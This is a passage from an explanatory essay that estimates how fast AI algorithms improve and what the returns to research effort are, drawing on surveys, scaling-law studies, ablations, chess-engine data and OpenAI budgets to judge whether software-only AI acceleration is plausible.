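Even if the assumption is right, AI Impacts asked about the price of hardware, not about halving the growth of compute, and price explains only part of that growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. If they had spent the same amounts while hardware prices fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold, they would have ended the decade with a quarter of the compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the midpoint of that range, this would reduce its logarithmic growth over the decade by only 9%, and progress in the model without labor would also fall by 9%. Respondents could still defend an answer of 50% or 60%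 if they thought that expensive hardware would have discouraged most of the spending.

### Which answers the models can reproduce

If respondents were counting doublings, a model with r = 1 cannot reproduce the medians for researchers, hardware, funding or algorithms, because the losses it predicts are all too small. The largest predicted loss, from halving algorithmic progress, is roughly 20% to 25% of overall progress, while the median answer is 50%.

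The model does much better if we measure progress by the length of task that AI can complete at the end of the decade. The table below uses r = 1, efficiency that triples every year and the 0.45% response of the time horizon to compute. In the first row, labor is the only research input, which makes the loss as large as possible. Halving funding halves both training compute and research effort, so effective compute ends up at a quarter of its actual level.

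| Scenario | Median loss, 2016 and 2022 | Calculated loss in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30%, 25% | 27% |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50%, 60% | 47% to 72% |
| Half the funding | 40%, 35% | 47% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50%, 50% | 92% |

The lower figure for hardware applies if chips matter only for training, and the higher one if experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. On this measure, the medians for researchers and hardware are consistent with returns close to 1, and the median for funding is somewhat low.

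The answer on algorithms doesn't fit. Half as many doublings would leave algorithms 243 times less efficient after ten years, which would shorten the time horizon by 92%. If "half as much progress" instead meant half the final efficiency, the time horizon would be only 27% shorter. Some respondents may have reasoned that half as much progress in algorithms means half as much progress in AI. The mismatch is worse in the 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues found that respondents ranked halving algorithmic progress among the least damaging scenarios. The median for training data remains untested because none of these models includes an estimated effect of data.

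The close match for researchers is weak evidence that r is near 1. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, after all three surveys, so no respondent could have had it in mind. A stronger or weaker response to compute would also change every figure in the table. If capability rose in proportion to effective compute, the calculated loss from halving the number of researchers would be 50%, and the same survey answers would imply an r of about 0.4 or 0.5. Still, the medians of 25% and 30% by themselves contradict historical estimates near 1 only if respondents were counting doublings, and their answers on hardware and algorithms suggest that most were not.

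## Measuring algorithmic progress and dividing the credit

The returns to research implied by a survey answer depend heavily on how fast algorithms improved, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

Analysts can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much AI capabilities grew, estimate how much of that growth came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better technique. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to growth accounting, where the "Solow residual" is the part of an economy's growth that doesn't come from more workers and machines. Like the Solow residual, the remainder includes whatever the analyst left out, such as better data and errors in measuring compute.

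### Progress as a remainder

Algorithmic progress is simplest to measure when two models perform equally well. Suppose a company trained one model in 2022 with 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute) and another in 2024 with 10^23 FLOP, and both score 60% on the same test. The newer methods needed a tenth of the compute, so A rose tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

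Models rarely match so neatly, so the analyst usually needs a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute. Suppose the 2024 model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 75%, and that reaching 75% with the 2022 methods would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute rose 40-fold from the 2022 model's 10^24 FLOP, with a factor of 4 from extra compute and a factor of 10 from better technique. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives technique 62% of the credit and compute 38%.

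A growth rate estimated from a single pair of models is unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute and does far better on a multiple-choice exam. The comparison implies gains of two- to fivefold a year. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 244-million-fold.

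A larger sample smooths out such accidents. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and accuracy at predicting text. They then fitted a scaling law with a time trend, which in simplified notation is

loss = a / (N e^(ut))^p + b / (D e^(vt))^q

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the year of publication. The time trends u and v are the yearly rates at which better technique makes each parameter and each word of text more effective. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, better technique raises effective compute at the rate u + v.

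In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year (95% confidence interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted results for models left out of the fit gave a similar central estimate.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average how much each factor improves the predictions over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the models compared. Algorithms contributed 19% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but only 7% between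 a 2018 model and GPT-3, probably because spending on compute had risen sharply in the meantime.

### Why the estimates run from threefold to tenfold

Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions. Whitfill and colleagues worked backwards from the growth of the time horizon to capture some of the gains from post-training.

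Their method starts with a time horizon that doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. Since 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Dividing by the fourfold yearly growth in training compute leaves 3.4-fold yearly algorithmic progress. The full calculation gives 3.5, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37.

The interval is so wide partly because small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the remainder. If 1% more compute lengthened the horizon by 0.35%, the same arithmetic would give 7.4-fold a year, and at 0.6% it would give 1.8-fold. Whitfill and colleagues used only two families of models to estimate how the horizon responds to compute.

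Anson Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. He collected the estimates in the table, including two from 2025 based on benchmark scores. Aaron Scher produced one of these, and Ho produced the other with a different group of co-authors.

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Yearly gain | Range |
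|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and others (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 16-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | General judgment | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the variation comes from what each estimate covers. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved about as much as they would have with ten times more pretraining compute. An estimate based on text prediction up to 2023 leaves out these gains. Benchmark-based estimates include them but can exaggerate progress if developers tune their models to the tests. Even the broader estimates mostly reflect pretraining, because companies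 publish little about how much compute they use afterwards.

Statistical assumptions matter at least as much. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the analysis would overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate the effect of algorithms. If developers with less compute had better methods, the error would go the other way. According to Anson Ho, a critique by Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the 2024 estimate as much as nine times too fast. Ho calls the critique potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

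Some compute also goes uncounted. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT model with 3% of its training compute. If an analyst counts only the small model's compute, this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, though the small model could not exist without the large one.

Insiders' figures can have the opposite problem and count the same compute twice. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes how such a figure could be too high. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain,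 although an outsider who counts the new chips has already included that gain as compute. The post's author has never trained a language model and only suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains of this kind.

The evidence supports a gain of several-fold a year but doesn't show whether the figure is closer to three or ten. Over nine years, threefold annual growth would make algorithms about 20,000 times as efficient, and tenfold growth a billion times. Anson Ho himself finds the higher figures hard to reconcile with the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain, yet their designs look fairly similar.

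### Testing the innovations directly

If algorithms became thousands of times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify the innovations responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

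Most changes mattered little. Better normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range) and better optimisers (the rules for adjusting its parameters) each saved less than half the compute. Newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order saved less, and the common schedules for adjusting the learning rate barely differed in their effect. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from the change of architecture described below, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the innovations together delivered only 7.9-fold.

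Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. The combined estimate was 76-fold, smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold by a factor of about 290.

Their explanation is that a few innovations help more at larger scales. To test this, they trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, today's standard architecture; a "retro" transformer without the later refinements; and an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers began replacing in 2017. The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the refinements helped about equally at every size. But the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9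 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to T^(−p) for an LSTM and T^(−q) for a transformer, where T is training compute and q is larger than p. The transformer then cuts the compute needed by a factor proportional to T^(1−p/q). If p were 80% of q, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 2.5, even if nobody invented anything new. If p equalled q, the saving would be the same at every scale.

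The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that training data should grow as fast as model size. The two methods give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones.

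Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these patterns to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they considered. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as small as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the contrast as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

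This makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

The frontier figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 scale, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, which might have scaled better with more tuning. The experiments did not cover changes in training data or anything invented after 2023. They give good evidence that the size of an algorithmic gain can depend on scale, but only a rough idea of how much of the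 historical gain depended on it.

### If training compute stops growing

Scale-dependent progress matters most for software-only acceleration, where chips are fixed. The usual accounting model is C = A · T, where C is a measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. The table starts from A = T = 100, where both models give a capability of 10,000.

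| Change | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms twice as good | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Twice the training compute | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Both | 40,000 | 40,000 |

When algorithms and compute grow together, as they have for the past decade, the two models give the same results. Once compute stops growing, each further doubling of A still doubles capability under C = A · T, but under the alternative, capability can never exceed T², however many researchers are at work.

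The alternative also shows how an analyst using growth accounting can mistake more compute for new ideas. Dividing C by T to find the quality of the algorithms gives min(A, T), which equals T if good algorithms already exist and only compute is lacking. Doubling the compute then looks like a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, even if no research took place. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point with an imaginary field that adopts transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, measured algorithmic efficiency rises by 39% a year.

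Limited compute may also hinder discovery. A method that yields large gains only in large training runs looks modest in a small test, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years has good reason to look for methods that will exploit them, and little reason to perfect small training runs or look for algorithms that need more compute than it will ever have. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers could work on making small runs more efficient, as academic groups already do to some extent.

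The reply is plausible but untested, because training compute has never stopped growing for long. Small-scale methods improved slowly, with a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, when few people had a strong incentive to work on them. We don't know how fast they could improve if millions of AI researchers worked on them. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is more encouraging, but some of that fall may come from code that uses chips more efficiently, and such gains are limited.

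### Better data counted as better algorithms

The remainder also includes improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that these account for most of what analysts have called algorithmic progress in recent years. His main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. By his account, their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people want models to do. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

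Spending on training data supports the same conclusion. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply this data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell. He acknowledges that he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

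Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the designs on the datasets in different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest design by a factor of 3.7.

Data and design together raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two overlap when measured in compute, much like the components Gundlach and colleagues tested. The joint rate is well below the threefold a year in Ho and colleagues' study. Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to benefit from several of the newer methods. They also left out synthetic data and expert-written data.

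The result may not carry over to the largest models. Careful data filtering helps a small model because it has little capacity to waste, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much further gain better selection can bring. Designs, meanwhile, may deserve more credit than the 3.7-fold figure suggests, because many of them were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit.

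The share of credit that goes to data also depends on how progress is measured. Data aimed at exam questions should raise benchmark scores much more than it helps models predict Wikipedia articles, which were part of the text on which Ho and colleagues measured loss. Millidge's argument therefore applies most strongly to estimates based on benchmarks or time horizons, which are also the higher ones. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so their threefold figure may include some of both.

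If most of the progress came from data, the consequences for software-only acceleration are mixed. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could improve datasets quickly by filtering the data in many ways, training a model on each version and comparing the results. But some data has to be collected outside the laboratory, which takes time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

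### How the accounts compare with the experts' ranking

Respondents to the 2023 survey ranked hardware costs above algorithms, but their answers were fairly even, and Grace and colleagues took this as evidence that cheap computing was not the dominant driver of progress. The survey asked only about the price of computing, not about spending on it, so their reading may not conflict with Ho and colleagues' growth accounting, which attributes 58% or more of progress to compute.

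A rough calculation separates the two by combining the survey's 20-fold fall in hardware costs over a decade with Ho and colleagues' figures for 2014 to 2023.

| Source of growth in effective compute | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 20 | 13% |
| More spending on compute | 50,000 | 45% |
| Better algorithms and data | 22,000 | 42% |

On these numbers, Grace and colleagues were right that cheap computing did not dominate, even though the quantity of compute mattered more than anything else. The respondents' ranking looks wrong, because algorithms contributed three times as much as hardware prices. The ranking could still be right if much of the spending also depended on cheap hardware.

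Allowing for scale-dependent progress brings the accounts closer to the experts' judgments. With Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3,360 in place of 22,000, methods that help equally at every scale contribute only about 4% of the total growth. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction contribute about a third, but most of that gain appeared only because developers also bought far more compute. Patel and Han's results also fit the ranking, since respondents in 2023 expected a larger loss from halving the work on training data than from halving algorithmic progress. The match is loose because the survey asked about the size and availability of datasets, while much of the measured gain came from their quality.

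When a transformer is trained on a huge cluster, growth accounting has to divide the credit between the architecture and the chips, and any division is partly a convention. Respondents can answer the survey question without dividing the credit, so their answers need not match the growth-accounting shares.

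## Estimating returns to research from historical data

An analyst can estimate r, the returns to research, by comparing measurements of algorithmic progress with the growth of research effort over the same years. If efficiency tripled every year, r was 1 if effort also tripled every year, and 6 if effort grew by only 20% a year.

The analyst therefore chooses one data series to represent efficiency, another to represent effort, and a statistical method to relate them. Each choice can move r across 1, the threshold for software-only acceleration in the simplest model.

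### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimator needs only two numbers. It uses the steady-growth form of the Jones law,

r = g_A / g_R

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Both are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so a tripling counts as 1.10 and a tenfold increase as 2.30.

Experimental compute and labor usually grow at different rates, so the estimator averages them, with weights taken from the research budget:

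g_R = s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L

Here g_K is the growth rate of experimental compute, g_L is the growth rate of research labor, and s is compute's share of spending. To see why spending shares are the right weights, suppose a laboratory spends $2 on compute for every $1 on researchers, so that adding 1% to its compute costs twice as much as adding 1% to its staff. If the extra compute did not also add twice as much to research effort, the laboratory could get more research for the same money by shifting its budget. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, the elasticities add up to 1, so they are two thirds for compute and one third for labor. The argument fails if the laboratory can't buy all the chips it wants at the market price.

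If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r = 1.10 / 1.10 = 1. If effort triples every year but efficiency grows tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess for language models, r = 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1.

The estimator also assumes that the pace of progress is steady. When it isn't, the growth rate of A itself changes at the rate λg_R − βg_A. Calling that rate a and solving for λ/β gives

r = g_A / (g_R − a/λ)

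The simple ratio underestimates r when progress is speeding up and overestimates it when progress is slowing down. For example, suppose efficiency and effort are both tripling each year and λ is 0.6. If the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 10% a year, r is 1.18 instead of 1. If it is falling by 10% a year, r is 0.87.

### What to count as progress and as effort

The output series has to be in suitable units. The Jones law fits a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does, and Erdil and colleagues use this property to choose between a measurement, its logarithm and its exponential. A chess engine's rating, for example, rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time its computing time doubles, so efficiency corresponds to the exponential of the rating.

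Accuracy on a benchmark is harder to fit into this framework because it can't exceed 100%. Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of machine learning, described in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, measured progress with widely used benchmarks of this kind, including 56 measures for computer vision. It measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic. Progress did not visibly speed up as the number of authors grew, so each author was adding less than before.

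We can't tell from this decline whether r is high or low, and the same is true of the declines that Bloom and colleagues found. If the number of authors doubles every year while efficiency triples, the growth rate per author halves every year, yet r is 1.58.

Measuring effort is usually harder than measuring progress. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count often grows much faster in a young field because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower r. Spending figures can overstate the growth in effort, because a rush of money into a field can raise salaries and other prices, and doubling the budget then buys less than twice the research.

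Sometimes no defensible data series for research effort exists. Bloom and colleagues wanted their study of research productivity to include the price of light, whose fall is well documented. They left it out because they could not construct a series that captured all the relevant research, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Language models raise much the same difficulty, since they draw on many parts of computer science.

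Erdil and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any measure of effort: a model that includes it should explain the output series better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They often found that no available measure met this standard.

### What fuller statistical methods add

With enough data, an analyst can estimate λ and β separately instead of only their ratio. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

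ln(growth rate of A) = constant − β ln A + λ ln R

where R is research effort. This is close to a standard linear regression. If effort jumps while efficiency has barely changed, the response of the growth rate shows how large λ is. If efficiency rises while effort stays level, the slowdown shows how large β is. The regression needs at least four measurements of A, and many more if the data are noisy. It also breaks down when efficiency fails to rise between measurements, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

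Maximum likelihood avoids that restriction. Erdil and colleagues add random setbacks and sudden jumps to the Jones law, then find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. The drawback is that the analyst must describe the randomness correctly. They compare several reasonable descriptions and find that the choice can change the estimates substantially.

Bayesian methods suit fields with very little data. The analyst starts with a wide range of possible values for each parameter, called a prior, and gives more weight to the values that fit the evidence. This works even with a single growth rate, although the analyst then cannot check whether the model fits.

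No method can separate λ from β if efficiency and effort both grow smoothly. If each doubles every year for twenty years, a model with λ = β = 0.3 fits the history perfectly, and so does one with λ = β = 1. These data determine only r, which is 1. To estimate λ and β separately, an analyst needs years in which effort and efficiency moved differently, for example because a funding boom or a hiring freeze suddenly changed effort. Without such years, λ and the initial effect of a sudden increase in effort remain unknown.

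A long record can be nearly useless for separating the exponents if efficiency and effort are highly correlated. If their logarithms have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In Bloom and colleagues' yearly data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years provide about as much information as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

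Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to these data and estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They estimated the ratio of the two, r, much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. But the data provide only weak evidence that it is. λ was negative in 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, which would mean that more research slows progress, and a formal test could not reject the possibility that researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). The number of researchers may be a poor measure of the effort that raised American productivity, which is a more natural explanation than that research was useless. If so, the estimate of r is also unreliable, despite its small standard error.

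### Chess, the best-documented case

The open-source chess engine Stockfish has a detailed history of its efficiency, which is rare for software. Its developers estimate how many rating points the engine gains as they update it. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time, at about 99 points per doubling, and obtained 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tests proposed changes.

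Testing activity rose and fell in ways that efficiency did not, so the effects of the two exponents could be separated fairly well. The estimates were 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08) and 0.48 for β (standard error 0.07), which gives an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). This is about one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out an r above 1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value implied by the fitted exponents. With those exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish did much better than that during the period, perhaps because many easy improvements were still available, and perhaps because of luck. In 2020, the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped.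 A simple ratio calculated from a few unusually good years of AI research could be too high for the same reasons.

The chess data meet the minimum standard that the American productivity data failed, since a test rejects the hypothesis that effort had no effect (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the measurements and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were only slightly better than those of a model in which testing had no effect.

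Erdil and colleagues could not establish that testing caused the progress. Volunteers may run more tests when the project has promising ideas, in which case testing and efficiency would rise together even if extra tests achieved little. Economists address this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. For example, a power cut that took many of the testers' computers offline would be an instrument. Erdil and colleagues looked for a usable one and found none.

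Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the chess data are much better. But chess engines are very different from language models. The estimate also measures effort by counting tests, not developers or ideas. The r of 0.83 therefore mostly describes the returns to running more experiments, and it is weaker evidence of what more researchers could achieve with the same number of tests.

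### Fields with only one growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on each subject and applied the Bayesian method. SAT solvers, one of the four, are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as scheduling deliveries. The growth in authors shown in the table is calculated backward from the simple ratio.

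| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Yearly growth in authors | r, simple ratio | r, Bayesian median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

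All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that case has the weakest measurement of progress. Erdil and colleagues estimated progress from a statement in a study's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. Progress on individual SAT problems was sometimes much faster or slower.

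The Bayesian medians stay fairly close to the simple ratios, as expected when each rests on one growth rate. The method mainly adds an interval. Before seeing any data, the prior put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, so a single growth rate narrowed the range greatly. But some of that narrowing comes from how the prior was built. Erdil and colleagues chose it so that efficiency and effort would typically both grow exponentially, and they warn that the results are sensitive to such choices. The intervals also take the data as given, and would be wider if they allowed for the possibility that the number of authors is the wrong measure of research effort.

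The individual exponents remain almost unknown. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 22% at the lower end of that interval and by a factor of 64 at the upper end.

Much of the later literature depends on these few numbers, so when several models assume an r slightly above 1, they are mostly repeating one set of calculations. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes its default r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues and allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in the difficulty exponent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also draws heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates.

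### Adjusting the estimates for modern AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives the most optimistic reading of the evidence, with a best guess that r is between 1 and 4. They also start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, giving most weight to computer vision. They add that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI found an r at least as high for language models.

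Computer vision researchers measured the compute needed to train a system, but the simplest model of software-only acceleration is about the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson think the difference may not matter much. When OpenAI measured both for image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency doubled every 15 months.

They also roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. For problems with very large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year. From 1970 to 2014, the number of American programming jobs grew about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

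Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on this figure, and the algorithms vary widely around the median. Close to half of the families hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. With effort growing at 7% a year, r would be near 0 for the first group and 10 or more for the second. The number of programmers is also a poor measure of how many people worked on any one family.

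Two adjustments then raise the estimates. The first covers improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning a finished model, giving it tools, or making it run faster. Anthropic informally estimated that these were worth a threefold yearly increase in training compute, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. Together they come to 8.4-fold a year, which roughly doubles g_A and therefore r. The second adjustment is for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Eth and Davidson suggest that this might double r again.

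The first adjustment is reasonable for efficiency estimates that cover only pretraining, such as the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found. But the highest recent estimates, including Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain, already cover post-training. Doubling the r of 2.1 that follows from a tenfold gain would count post-training improvements twice.

Eth and Davidson offer no measurement to support the second adjustment, which could go in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that smarter AI researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise the effective r. But if the output that matters is intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, r would be lower.

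Returns as high as 4 would have precedent in computing. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought concedes that these figures may be too high, because the gains attributed to research came partly from economies of scale and from workers getting better at their jobs.

### Papers, staff and chips

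Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. First, they repeated the Bayesian method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers, on the reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide and overlapped heavily.

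Their other approach uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They estimated compute growth from its annual spending on compute and labor growth from its number of staff. For the weights, they started from its 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises that share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on 67%.

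| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.7 | 1.30 |
| Staff | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Research effort (weighted) | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.0 | 1.10 |

Dividing 1.10 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. The budget share is uncertain but has little effect on the result, since a share of 59% gives 0.99 and 75% gives 0.93. The result is close to the r of 0.9 to 1.1 that the AI Impacts medians imply if respondents judged progress by the length of task AI can complete. Both figures depend heavily on their assumptions, however, which makes the match weaker evidence.

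Ho and Whitfill criticize their own data because the number of papers leaves out compute and may miss much of the work of training models. The OpenAI figures show how much omitting compute can matter. If staff were the only input, effort would have grown at a rate of 0.85 and r would be 1.29. The estimate for computer vision may have the same problem. The number of authors grew by 89% a year, which gives an r of 1.45, but r falls to 0.81 if experimental compute in the field grew fourfold a year and deserves a weight of two thirds.

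Counting papers by field also misses ideas from other fields. Transformers, the basis of modern language models, use residual connections, which draw heavily on earlier work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out, but adding every vision paper would include too much, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

The OpenAI figures leave out research at universities and other companies, which matters if that research helped produce the threefold yearly gain. Suppose outside research was as important as OpenAI's own effort at the start and grew by 50% a year. Total effort would then have grown about 2.6-fold a year over three years, and r would be 1.15. If outside research had been ten times as important at the start, total effort would have grown only 1.8-fold a year, and r would be 1.85. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would probably raise their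 estimate for this reason, but they add that ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

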